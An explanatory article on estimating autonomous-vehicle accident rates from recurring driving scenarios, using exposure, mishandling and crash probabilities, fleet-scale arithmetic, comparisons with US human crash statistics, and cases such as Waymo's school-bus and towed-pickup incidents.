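# Rare-event reliability of autonomous vehicles: estimating, judging and closing a recurring failure

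## What one accident per vehicle per year amounts to

The rare-event reliability of an autonomous vehicle is how often it fails in driving situations that make up a small part of its mileage but keep recurring. A vehicle can drive well almost everywhere and still fail repeatedly at stopped school buses or coned-off freeway lanes. Rare-event reliability became a practical concern with robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In September 2026, Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, the largest US operator, reported over 270 million driverless miles through the end of June, enough for even an uncommon situation to occur many times.

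Suppose that one such situation causes one accident per vehicle per year. Whether that is a lot depends on how far the vehicles drive, how many there are and what counts as an accident. The rate was chosen because it is a round number, and no company has reported it for its own fleet.

### Driverless operation and its terms

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving, with no human expected to take over. UN News (2026), reporting on a new UN regulation for these systems, lists the driving tasks as steering, accelerating, decelerating and signalling. Engineers use the term ADS a little more widely. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard the term comes from, applies it to Levels 3 to 5 of driving automation, at which the system performs the complete driving task.

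Those levels differ in how much a person must do. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, explains that a vehicle with "conditional automation" may still prompt a human to take over. One with "high automation" drives itself in certain conditions without needing anyone, and "full automation" would cover every road and all weather in which a human can drive. Robotaxis use high automation. The conditions in which the system may drive itself, including roads, hours, weather and speeds, are called its operational design domain (ODD).

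An ODD is fairly coarse. A city street open to robotaxis on a weekday afternoon also has school buses, so the vehicle needs to cope with them in ordinary service. A scenario is narrower. It is a kind of driving situation defined well enough that two people would agree whether a vehicle has met it. Each time one vehicle meets the scenario counts as an encounter.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which describes one encounter in detail. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The bus's red lights were flashing, and its stop arm and crossing control arm were extended. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passing the crossing arm near students who were getting off, and drove away down the bus's left side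 past the stop arm. No safety operator was in the car. NHTSA recorded one incident, no crash and no injury.

The car mishandled that encounter. A mishandling is an encounter in which the system does the wrong thing, whether or not it hits anything, while an accident requires a collision. In a June letter, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a Waymo software recall, filed because the software might let a vehicle enter a closed freeway construction zone. A recall is a formal filing that a safety defect exists and that the company will remedy it, usually by an update. Driving into the zone is already a mishandling, and the probability that the vehicle then hits a barrier or a worker has to be estimated separately.

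### The formula and an invented example

Three quantities determine how many accidents a scenario causes:

r = n × f × c

The exposure n is the number of encounters per vehicle per year. The mishandling probability f is the fraction of encounters in which the system does the wrong thing, and the crash probability c is the fraction of those mishandled encounters that end in a collision. The scenario accident rate r is the product of n, f and c. Because f and c have no units, r is measured per vehicle per year, like n, but counts accidents instead of encounters. A vehicle-year is one vehicle in service for one year, so 1,000 vehicles accumulate 1,000 vehicle-years in a year.

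Now take an invented scenario that each vehicle meets 200 times a year, or about four times a week. The system mishandles 1 encounter in 20, and 1 mishandling in 10 ends in a collision:

r = 200 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1

Each vehicle therefore mishandles the scenario ten times a year on average, and one of those times leads to an accident. The chance of an accident per encounter is 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 200, so 99.5% of encounters end without one. A rider who watched the vehicle get through the difficult spot a few dozen times could easily conclude that it handles the spot reliably.

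Quite different situations can produce the same accident rate, so the rate alone does not distinguish them. If a vehicle meets a situation 2,000 times a year, mishandles 1 encounter in 100, and crashes in 1 of every 20 it mishandles, r is again 1. It is also 1 if the vehicle meets a situation only four times a year, mishandles half of the encounters, and crashes in half of those. An engineer would treat the first case as an occasional lapse in something the system mostly does well, and the second as a near-total inability to handle the situation.

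The formula also leaves out some collisions. If the ADS stops correctly for the bus and a human driver hits the automated vehicle from behind, the ADS has not mishandled the encounter, so the crash is not counted in r. General crash statistics include such crashes, which matters when comparing them with r.

### From vehicle-years to miles

Most road-safety statistics are given per mile, so converting one accident per vehicle per year to the same terms requires an estimate of annual mileage. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that 2,000 vehicles had the Waymo system it was investigating and that the company was driving about two million miles a week. That is about 104 million miles a year, or 52,000 miles per vehicle.

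Newer figures give a similar result. Waymo reported a pace of over 4 million miles a week in a later safety update, and the June 2026 recall covered 3,871 units, which works out to about 54,000 miles per vehicle a year. This estimate is approximate because the two figures have different dates and the recall covered only the fifth generation of the system. The company's cumulative totals allow a steadier check over a full quarter. Waymo (2026) had counted more than 220 million miles through the end of March, so the 270 million through June imply roughly 50 million miles in a quarter and 200 million in a year. Divided among 3,871 vehicles, that is about 52,000 miles each. An estimate of 50,000 miles a year is within 10% of all three results.

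At 50,000 miles per vehicle-year, one accident per vehicle-year is 20 accidents per million miles. At that mileage, a vehicle in the invented example has an encounter every 250 miles, a mishandling every 5,000 and an accident every 50,000.

A privately owned car is driven far fewer miles than a robotaxi. US light-duty vehicles averaged 10,787 miles in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Annual Vehicle Distance Traveled in Miles and Related Data* (2026). That average covers all cars, vans, pickups and SUVs, including company and rental vehicles. At that mileage, a car that had one accident a year from a single scenario would have about 93 such accidents per million miles, more than four times the robotaxi's figure.

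If the robotaxi's software ran in a private car, on roads where the scenario is equally common per mile, the car would meet the scenario about 43 times a year instead of 200. It would then have 0.22 accidents a year, or one roughly every four and a half years. A rate of one accident per vehicle per year is therefore incomplete without the annual mileage. A developer who moved from robotaxis to private cars could report nearly 80% fewer accidents per vehicle without fixing anything in the software.

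### The rate beside human crashes

NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) estimates that American drivers had 6,180,241 police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion vehicle-miles in 2024, or about 1.9 per million miles. The invented scenario alone would cause 20 accidents per million miles, more than ten times the human rate for police-reported crashes of all kinds.

That ratio overstates the gap because of how crashes are counted. NHTSA includes only crashes reported by the police. Of these, 36,297 were fatal, about 1.68 million injured someone without killing anyone, and about 4.47 million, or 72%, damaged only property. NHTSA also counts a collision between two cars as one crash, whereas r counts accidents per vehicle, so the same collision adds one accident for each car.

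The National Safety Council, a US non-profit safety organisation, publishes the numbers to correct for both. It lists 10,945,000 vehicles in those 6.18 million police-reported crashes, which gives about 3.3 involvements per million miles. It also estimates that, with unreported crashes included, there were 13.1 million crashes involving 23.3 million vehicles. This raises the human figure to about 7.1 involvements per million miles.

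| What one counts | Human drivers, US 2024, per million miles | Invented scenario (20 per million miles) as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 1.9 | 10.7 |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Vehicles in all crashes, reported or not (estimate) | 7.1 | 2.8 |

The bottom row is the closest match if "accident" in the example means any contact, since a robotaxi operator can log a scrape that two human drivers would settle between themselves. It is also the least certain, because nobody can count unreported crashes directly. Kalra and Paddock, using older data, put the rate at 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, or about 3.8 with unreported ones included. The council's 13.1 million crashes, also counted per crash, work out to 4.0 per million miles, so the size of the correction has at least stayed similar.

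Even in the most lenient row, the accident rate from this one situation is well above the human total, which covers every situation drivers meet in a year. Accidents in other situations would add to the 20 per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock report that cars from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and were in 11 crashes, seven of them too minor to warrant a report to the motor vehicle authorities. At 20 accidents per million miles, the rate in one scenario, that fleet would have had about 26. The cars had trained operators on board who could take control, so the count of 11 understates how often the software of the time would have crashed on its own.

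To decide whether to run the vehicles, an operator needs a comparison matched by road type and accident severity. The national rate is not enough because it combines rural interstates with city streets and motorcycles with heavy trucks.

### One car and a whole fleet

Multiplying the rate by the number of vehicles turns an annual event into a daily one.

| Fleet | Accidents per year | Accidents per day | Average time between accidents | Mishandlings per day |
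|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 vehicles | 10 | 0.03 | 5 weeks | 0.3 |
| 1,000 vehicles | 1,000 | 2.7 | 9 hours | 27 |
| 4,000 vehicles | 4,000 | 11 | 2 hours | 110 |
| 1 million vehicles | 1 million | 2,740 | 32 seconds | 27,400 |

Ten vehicles would make a small pilot. Waymo's present fleet is about 4,000 vehicles, according to Ramirez's Reuters article *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. The news site Semafor has reported that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. A fleet of that size would have 55 accidents a day in the invented scenario. A million vehicles would be fewer than one in 270 of the light-duty vehicles registered in the US in 2024.

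The person who owns or rides in one of these vehicles sees almost nothing of this. Kalra and Paddock define reliability as the probability of getting through any given mile without a failure. For the robotaxi in the example that probability is 1 − 20/1,000,000, or 99.998%. To find the chance of getting through a whole year, one multiplies the figure by itself once for each mile driven:

0.99998^50,000 ≈ 0.37

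In a given year, 37% of vehicles have no accident from this scenario, although the fleet averages one per vehicle. Another 37% have exactly one, about 18% have two, and 8% have three or more. About 98% of vehicles have no such accident in a given week, and 99.7% have none on a given day.

This calculation treats all vehicles as alike and each mile as independent of the last. In real fleets, exposure varies, since a car that spends its afternoons near schools will meet more buses than one that shuttles to the airport. This variation makes the problem even harder to notice. If half the vehicles met the scenario 400 times a year and the other half never did, the fleet would still average one accident per vehicle-year, but 57% of vehicles would now finish the year without one, and their owners would not have seen the fault.

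An owner whose car did have an accident would learn little more from it. One collision in a year is consistent with a rate of one a year, but also with bad luck at a rate of one every ten years. The mishandlings are more informative because they are ten times as frequent, but they still average only one every five weeks, and a passenger looking at a phone may not notice that the car has passed a school bus's stop arm.

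A ten-vehicle pilot could also miss the problem. In a month it would drive around 42,000 miles and have a 43% chance of recording no accidents from the scenario. With 1,000 vehicles, the operator should expect 19 accidents a week, and about one day in 15 would pass without any. Confidence intervals are needed to judge how precisely such a count estimates the true rate, but nobody at the company could mistake it for bad luck.

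NHTSA used similar reasoning about fleet mileage in the Atlanta school bus incident, when it had only one media report about one car. The agency discussed the incident with Waymo and, given that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, judged the likelihood of earlier similar incidents to be "high".

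## Why one unsolved scenario produces a steady accident rate

NHTSA's step from one car in Atlanta to the whole fleet makes sense only if the other cars would have done the same thing. The cause was the way the car drove itself, rather than a fault specific to that car such as a worn brake pad, and every vehicle on a given software release drives itself the same way.

### A fault that every car shares

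A systematic fault is a flaw in design or software that, unlike random wear in a part, is shared by every vehicle running that software. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, describes software as pure design. It cannot wear out, so every failure comes from a design mistake.

This makes the usual hardware remedies much less useful. An engineer can guard against a computer burning out by fitting a second one, but a second computer with the same software will make the same mistake about the same school bus. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that standard redundancy methods do not account for design faults. Replacing the car would not help either, because the new one would have the same flaw.

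The vehicle in the invented example handles 19 encounters out of 20 correctly, even though the fault is always present, because a scenario covers many slightly different situations. Littlewood and Strigini trace software failures to specific, non-obvious combinations of events. Suppose that encounters with a stopped school bus come in 20 equally common versions, which differ in the angle of approach, the light and where the children are standing, and that the software gets one version wrong. The mishandling probability f is then 1/20, although the software does nothing at random.

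Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the failure probability of an autonomous vehicle along these lines, for its whole operational design domain. For a single scenario, their definition amounts to:

f = Σ p(v) × I(v)

Here p(v) is the fraction of encounters in which version v occurs, and I(v) is 1 if the system mishandles that version and 0 otherwise. The randomness comes from the traffic, which determines the version a car meets next.

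As long as the cars keep driving similar routes, they encounter the scenario at a roughly constant rate. A car that mishandles one version of it will make the same mistake if it meets that version again, whereas a person may drive more carefully after a fright. Engineers may be able to use the car's recordings to write or train a correction, but the correction reaches the road only with a new release. Until then, f stays the same, and accidents continue at the same average rate unless the operator reduces the exposure (by keeping cars away from schools, for example) or adds human supervision.

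Accidents that happen at a steady rate still come at irregular intervals. If a fleet averages 19 accidents a week, 12 in one week and 27 in the next would be quite normal. *Software reliability: Repetitive run experimentation and modeling* supports this with an experiment that ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs. The times between failures were very nearly exponentially distributed, as one would expect if the chance of failure stays constant however long the software has gone without failing. The failure rates of the individual errors also varied widely, which matters when a vehicle has more than one unsolved scenario.

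### Adding up the scenarios

The total accident rate R is the sum of the rates from all scenarios:

R = Σ rᵢ = Σ nᵢ × fᵢ × cᵢ

The scenarios must not overlap, or the sum would count an accident twice. If a car hits a cone beside a stopped school bus, someone has to assign the accident to only one scenario.

If the invented scenario causes 1 accident per vehicle-year and 200 other scenarios each cause 0.001, the others add 0.2, for a total of 1.2 accidents per vehicle-year.

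| Change to the software | Large scenario | 200 small scenarios | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | – |
| Halve every small rate | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 8% |
| Eliminate every small rate | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 17% |
| Halve the large rate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 42% |
| Eliminate the large rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 83% |

A developer could make the vehicle twice as good at 200 different things and reduce accidents by only 8%. The company could truthfully report many improvements, but a city counting collisions would hardly notice a change.

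Without the large term, 0.2 accidents per vehicle-year remain, or 4 per million miles at 50,000 miles a year. This is between the human rates of 3.3 for police-reported crashes and 7.1 when unreported crashes are included. Both human rates also count crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

Progress is then much slower. Each of the 200 remaining scenarios causes one accident a year in a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, so fixing any one lowers the total by half a percent.

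### Adams's 5,000-year faults

The split between one large term and many small ones is hypothetical, but Edward Adams found something similar in IBM's software. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reports that he examined every failure report for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) dates the customer reports to 1975 through 1980. Adams grouped the faults by the average time a user would wait for a given fault to cause a failure. The last column below applies the same waiting times to a fleet that accumulates 5,000 vehicle-years a year.

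| Average wait for a failure from one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures | Failures a year from one such fault, 5,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% | 1 |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% | 3 |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% | 10 |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% | 32 |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% | 100 |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% | 316 |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% | 1,000 |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% | 3,165 |

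The two most frequent classes contain 1.4% of the faults but cause 53.7% of the failures, while the two rarest contain 61.6% of the faults and cause 2.9% of the failures. Cobb and Mills report nearly the same distribution in all nine products, even though they were as different as an operating system and a programming language.

Later authors sometimes misquote the finding. Zhao and colleagues write that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", but the share is that high only if it includes the 1,580-year class. Littlewood and Strigini put the 5,000-year faults at about one third, as does Ladkin, who expresses the interval as 60,000 operational months.

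If a fault causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of a car's service, an individual car has a 0.2% chance of failing because of it in ten years. A fleet of 5,000 cars, a little larger than Waymo's present one, should still expect one such failure a year. If the software had 300 faults this rare, they would cause about 300 failures a year across the fleet, or nearly one a day, and roughly 190 different faults would be involved. Engineers investigating these failures would mostly be dealing with faults they had never seen before.

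The invented scenario is at the opposite end of the table. It causes ten mishandlings per vehicle-year, about 16 times the failure rate of a fault in the most frequent class in Adams's IBM data. Removing it would prevent more failures than removing thousands of rare faults.

It is unclear how far data on 1970s mainframe software apply to a system that has learned to drive from examples. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny, but one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. IBM had this information because it charged by machine usage. Without it, nobody can tell whether a fault seldom appears because it is rare or because few people run the program.

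### Whether rare scenarios put a ceiling on safety

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that rare faults may matter much more on the road than they did at IBM. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, asks what a developer would gain from a billion miles of testing if the vehicle had an unsafe "surprise" every million miles. He gives two examples with the same overall rate:

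- There are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. Testing reveals every kind about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all.
- There are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. Testing reveals only 1% of them. Fixing these improves the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

In the example with 100,000 kinds, the developer has driven a billion miles and fixed every problem that came up, but has achieved almost nothing. A distribution is heavy-tailed when its rare events are so numerous that together they make up a large part of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing alone. More simulation does not automatically solve this problem. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019)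 warn that debugging a system until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs those tests can find.

The argument depends on the shape of the tail, which Koopman treated as an open question in a slide titled "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)".

Adams's table offers one way to test the assumption. Each class of fault in it is about 3.2 times rarer than the next most frequent one, so the number of faults would have to grow by a factor of 3.2 at each step for the rare classes to cause as many failures as the frequent ones. It grows by a factor of 2.5 at most, and by only 1.2 at the rarest step. Fixing the 38% of faults that were more frequent than the 1,580-year class would have eliminated 97% of the failures. IBM's software therefore had many rare faults but not the ceiling Koopman describes. The evidence is weaker for the rarest faults, because the data omit any fault that no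 customer had reported by 1980.

A robotaxi company could test this more directly by checking how often surprises repeat in its own records. Over the 270 million miles Waymo had driven by the end of June, a vehicle that met one surprise per million miles would have met about 270. If there were 100 possible kinds of surprise, those 270 would include about 93 different kinds, most seen more than once, whereas with 100,000 possible kinds, nearly all 270 would be new. This assumes the company fixes nothing in the meantime, so in practice it would have to count the repeats that occur before each fix.

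The school bus violations were clearly repeats, so not every failure is a one-off. But repeated failures are far more likely to attract reporters and regulators, so the public cases are weak evidence of how common one-off failures are.

The count also depends on which surprises are treated as the same. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman stresses that many difficult cases are new combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks like a worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole, but the car should stop and then proceed in the first case and wait for the worker in the second. If one correction enables the system to handle a thousand such combinations, 100,000 surprises behave more like 100, and the ceiling rises a great deal. Koopman doubts that corrections work this reliably. He notes that retraining sometimes fails to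 fix even a known problem, and speculates that faulty behavior is harder to remove from systems trained end to end, from sensor data to driving decisions.

He now thinks the industry is unlikely to solve the heavy-tail training problem in the foreseeable future, and that the world will keep producing new situations anyway. This seems a reasonable warning about the 0.2 accidents per vehicle-year that remain in the worked example. But it is not a reason to expect the large scenario to persist, because a fleet encounters that scenario every day and has plenty of examples to learn from.

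### Human drivers and the 98% figure

Human drivers as a group also have a fairly steady accident rate, because the differences between millions of careful and careless drivers average out. Cars in a fleet with shared software don't differ in this way. If a release mishandles 1 encounter in 20, every car that runs it on similar routes has that same failure rate.

Violations recorded by Austin's school district seem to show the contrast. Cameras on its buses record vehicles that pass illegally, and the police mail a citation to the registered owner. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the district had issued more than 7,000 violations, 24 of them to Waymo vehicles. Assistant Chief Travis Pickford accepted that 24 might seem a small number, but said that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first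 semester did not receive a second one. Waymo's cars, however, kept committing violations after a software update in November and a recall in December.

The comparison is only partly fair, because Waymo is a single registered owner with many cars. Suppose it had 200 cars in the city and the 24 violations were spread among them at random. About 94% of the cars with a violation would have only one. If violations were counted by car, the fleet would look nearly as well behaved as the human drivers, even though its software had not improved between violations.

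The 98% figure is also weaker evidence of human learning than it appears. If 7,000 violations were spread at random across 175,000 equally careless drivers, 98% of the drivers caught would have only one, without anybody changing their behaviour. Real drivers differ in how often they meet a school bus, which would otherwise produce more repeat violations. Some of them therefore probably did learn from the fine, but we can't tell how many from the percentage alone.

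A fairer comparison would use the share of encounters with a stopped bus in which each kind of driver passes illegally. The camera counts cannot provide this because they omit the times a vehicle stopped correctly.

The assistant chief's main point holds despite these objections. A citation gives one person a reason to drive differently, but a citation to Waymo has no effect on the road until the company changes the software or restricts where the cars go. The advantage of shared software is that a correction that works reaches every car at once, which no number of mailed fines could do for Austin's drivers.

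### When the rate is not steady

The accident rate stays constant only while its components stay constant too. Zhao and colleagues consider it a useful approximation to assume that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, but they caution that this may not hold when the software or the environment changes.

Exposure to a scenario can vary with the season, since few school buses run in summer and roads flood during storms. If all of a scenario's accidents fall within a nine-month school year, an average of one accident per year means an annualized rate of 1.33 during term and zero in the holidays. An operator that installed an update in June could easily mistake the lack of accidents over the summer for a successful fix.

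Fleet growth can cancel out an improvement in the rate per vehicle. A company that halves its probability of mishandling the scenario while doubling its fleet will have as many accidents per day as before. If all the new cars are in one city, residents there will see no drop in collisions.

A new city can change all three components of the rate. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a product's reliability is always specific to an environment, and they saw no way to predict it for one environment from tests in another. Even if the software performs equally well everywhere, the average rate can change. Suppose a company doubles its fleet by opening in a city where each car meets the scenario 50 times a year instead of 200. The fleet-wide rate falls from 1 to 0.625 accidents per vehicle-year, although the rate in the original city is still 1.

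Some events affect many cars at once. A power outage, Koopman's example, could leave a large number of robotaxis needing help from remote staff. Accidents would then come in clusters, and an annual average would be a poor guide to how many people the operator needs on duty during the outage.

A new release can suddenly raise or lower the mishandling probability. Mills (1993) reports in *Zero-Defect Software*, citing earlier work by Adams, that fixing a fault creates a new one at least 15% of the time. The average fault in Adams's table causes a failure about once in 118 years. If new faults resembled the old ones, each fix would add, on average, one failure every 790 years. Fixing a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years would therefore cause about six times as many failures as it prevented.

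That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because testing before release should catch many of the more frequent new faults. Still, it suggests that a developer should be wary of changing the software to fix a very rare problem. For a scenario that each vehicle mishandles ten times a year, the same 15% risk is small compared with the benefit of a working fix.

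## Defining the scenario and counting encounters

The invented example assumed 200 encounters per vehicle per year. A real operator must first decide which situations belong to the scenario, then count the encounters. An engineer can start from a single event, describe the conditions that made it difficult, and widen the description until it covers every encounter with the same cause. The engineer then turns the description into a rule that a computer can run over driving logs.

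### From one tow truck to a scenario

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, towing a pickup truck backwards. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a Waymo car hit it from behind. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured no one.

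Tow trucks are common, so the engineer has to identify what was different about this one. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo said its software mispredicted the pickup's motion because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, meaning that the pickup stayed out of line with the truck towing it. The city and the turn lane aren't part of this explanation, so the engineer can leave them out of the description.

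Waymo's filing describes a defect that extends beyond the accident to any vehicle on tow whose rearmost axle is steered significantly, so that the vehicle stays at an angle and does not follow in the towing vehicle's tracks. The same cause might also affect other situations, such as a trailer sliding sideways on ice, which also points one way and moves another. To check, engineers can simulate both situations with the old software and the corrected version. If the old software makes the same mistake in both, and the correction removes it in both, they should count them as one scenario.

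In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) search for encounters using tags. Each tag records what an object is doing, such as braking or changing lanes, or its status, such as "leading vehicle", with a start and an end time. A particular combination of tags marks an encounter. For the towed pickup, the rule might require two vehicles to be less than 5 metres apart and move at the same speed for at least 3 seconds, while the rear one points more than 10 degrees away from its direction of travel. These thresholds are invented, but an engineer has to choose some. For example, in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) counted a car as braking only if its deceleration was at least 2 metres per second squared.

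The rule must also define where one encounter ends and the next begins. Two Waymo cars hit the pickup, which counts as two encounters and two accidents. But both cars ran the same software and met the same badly towed pickup, so the second collision adds little information about the mishandling probability f. Recording which encounters share a cause on the road helps keep later analysts from treating them as independent.

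A worse problem arises if the rule relies on the ability that failed. When software fails to recognise floodwater, a search for moments when it did recognise it will miss the most dangerous encounters. Engineers can instead run a slower, more accurate recognition program over the recordings, or have people watch a random sample.

Waymo described encounters with such a towing arrangement as "exceptionally rare". By February 2024 it had driven just over 10 million driverless miles, so two collisions amount to about 0.2 per million miles, or 0.01 per vehicle-year at 50,000 miles a year. That is a hundredth of the rate in the invented example. But the estimate is very rough because both collisions involved the same tow truck.

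### Functional, logical and concrete descriptions

People need plain words to discuss a hazard and exact numbers to repeat a test. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) therefore proposes three levels of description, which the ISO 3450x standards on test scenarios for automated driving also use. The table describes the towed pickup at each level, using invented values.

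| Level | Form | Towed pickup |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Words | A tow truck ahead pulls a vehicle that stays at an angle and sticks out into the automated car's lane |
| Logical | A range for each quantity | Angle 5–60°; overhang into the lane 0.2–2 m; tow truck at 10–45 mph; automated car at 10–45 mph |
| Concrete | One value for each quantity | Angle 25°; overhang 0.8 m; tow truck at 25 mph; automated car at 35 mph |

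A logical scenario contains many concrete ones. Trying ten values for each of the four quantities would mean testing 10,000 combinations. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) describes a further "abstract" level, between functional and logical, which puts the relations between road users into a form a computer can read, much as a rule for searching logs does.

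Every encounter on the road is a concrete scenario, since the truck has one angle and one speed. A kind of situation that many vehicles can meet is a set of concrete scenarios, which *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) calls a scenario class. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) likewise assigns an exposure to the functional scenario, and gives each concrete scenario a probability of occurring when the functional one occurs. In the earlier formula for f, the exposure corresponds to n and the conditional probabilities to p(v).

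De Gelder and Op den Camp also offer a way to decide how wide the logical ranges should be. If P is the probability that an encounter falls inside the ranges, they choose the ranges so that

n × (1 − P) = ε

where ε is the rate of outside encounters that one is prepared to accept. They measure both rates per hour of driving, but the equation works equally well per year. With 200 encounters per vehicle-year and a tolerance of one outside encounter every ten vehicle-years, 1 − P is 0.1/200, so the ranges must cover 99.95% of encounters. A developer who covered 99% would leave out two encounters per vehicle every year.

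Engineers can also build scenarios from the top down, without waiting for an event. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) explains that ISO 34502 does this by combining risk factors in perception, planning and control. The paper assumes that all vehicles in its highway scenarios behave reasonably, which excludes driving backwards and U-turns. A list built on that assumption would probably not include a tow truck going straight down a turn lane with a pickup swung out behind it, so there is good reason to start from events as well.

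### Definitions that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose the scenario is a school bus stopped with its stop arm out. Each vehicle meets it 200 times a year, mishandles ten of those encounters and has one accident. The table shows how these figures change if an analyst defines the scenario differently, assuming that the system makes no other mistakes and that one in ten mishandled encounters still ends in a collision.

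| Definition | Encounters per vehicle-year (n) | Mishandlings per vehicle-year | f | Accidents per vehicle-year (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any vehicle stopped ahead | 20,000 | 10 | 0.05% | 1 |
| School bus with its stop arm out | 200 | 10 | 5% | 1 |
| The same, met from a side street at dusk with children crossing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.01 |

The broadest definition makes the failure hard to see. The accident rate stays the same, because n rises by the same factor as f falls, but a developer could truthfully report that the system handles 99.95% of stopped vehicles correctly. An engineer who reviewed 100 of these encounters at random would have a 95% chance of finding no mishandling, compared with 0.6% under the school-bus definition.

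With the narrowest definition, a ten-vehicle pilot would record two encounters a year, too few for a useful estimate. The accident rate would also be misleading. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, the same fault would cause 1,000 accidents a year, but only ten would be counted under that definition and the other 990 would be spread across others. If the analyst divided the whole scenario this finely, one frequent failure would look like many rare ones, and nobody would prioritize fixing it.

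Defining a scenario more narrowly can quickly leave few events to count, as Popov and colleagues' data show. They sorted recordings of human driving by whether the car was at an intersection, whether it was going faster than 15 metres per second and whether it was braking. Cars began to brake while above that speed 2,870 times between intersections, but only twice at intersections. An estimate based on two events could easily be several times too high or too low.

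An operator can search with the broader definition and record the light, angle of approach and city for each encounter. It can then split the scenario where f differs and keep it whole where there are too few encounters to tell.

### Where encounter counts come from

Fleet logs are the most direct source, but several public records can help with a count or provide a check on it.

| Source | What it contributes | What it misses | Who has it |
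|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet logs | Encounters handled well and badly, with time and place | Anything the sensors or the search rule failed to pick up | The operator |
| School-bus timetables | Where and when buses should stop | Late buses, and whether a robotaxi was there | The school district |
| Road-closure permits | Location, dates and lanes of planned work | Emergency work, and cones placed differently from the plan | City and state authorities |
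| Weather records | Rainfall by hour and place | Whether a particular street flooded | Weather services, mostly in public |
| Map data | Speed limits, underpasses, creek crossings | When the hazard is present | Partly public; operators keep more detailed maps |

An outsider can combine these into a rough estimate. Suppose a school district's timetable lists 12,000 stops a day, with the stop arm out for 30 seconds at each. If the buses run for four hours a day, about 25 of them are at a stop at any moment. In a city with 2,000 miles of road, that is one stopped bus per 80 miles. A robotaxi that drives 25 miles during those hours would meet about 0.31 stopped buses a day, or 56 in a 180-day school year.

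The weak point of this estimate is the assumption that robotaxis and buses are spread evenly over the same roads. Only the operator knows where its cars were, but if they mostly carried passengers around downtown while the buses stopped in the suburbs, the true figure could be far below 56.

The operator can use outside records to estimate how many encounters its log search misses. Say the search finds 150 encounters with stopped buses, while location data from the buses place a robotaxi beside a stopped bus on 120 occasions, 90 of which the search also found. The search therefore found three quarters of the encounters in the bus data. If it finds the same share of all encounters, the true number is 150/0.75, or 200. This method assumes that the two sources miss encounters independently. If both tend to miss encounters on the same crowded streets, the estimate will be too low.

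Crash databases are a poor substitute for counting encounters, because they contain only the encounters that ended in a crash. Crash rates also differ between data sources. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) found a crash rate about ten times higher in a study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving than in crash records for light passenger vehicles in non-fatal crashes, although the study counted crashes and the records counted vehicles. Test libraries do not supply n either. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the scenarios in Waymo's collection are not weighted by how often they occur on the road.

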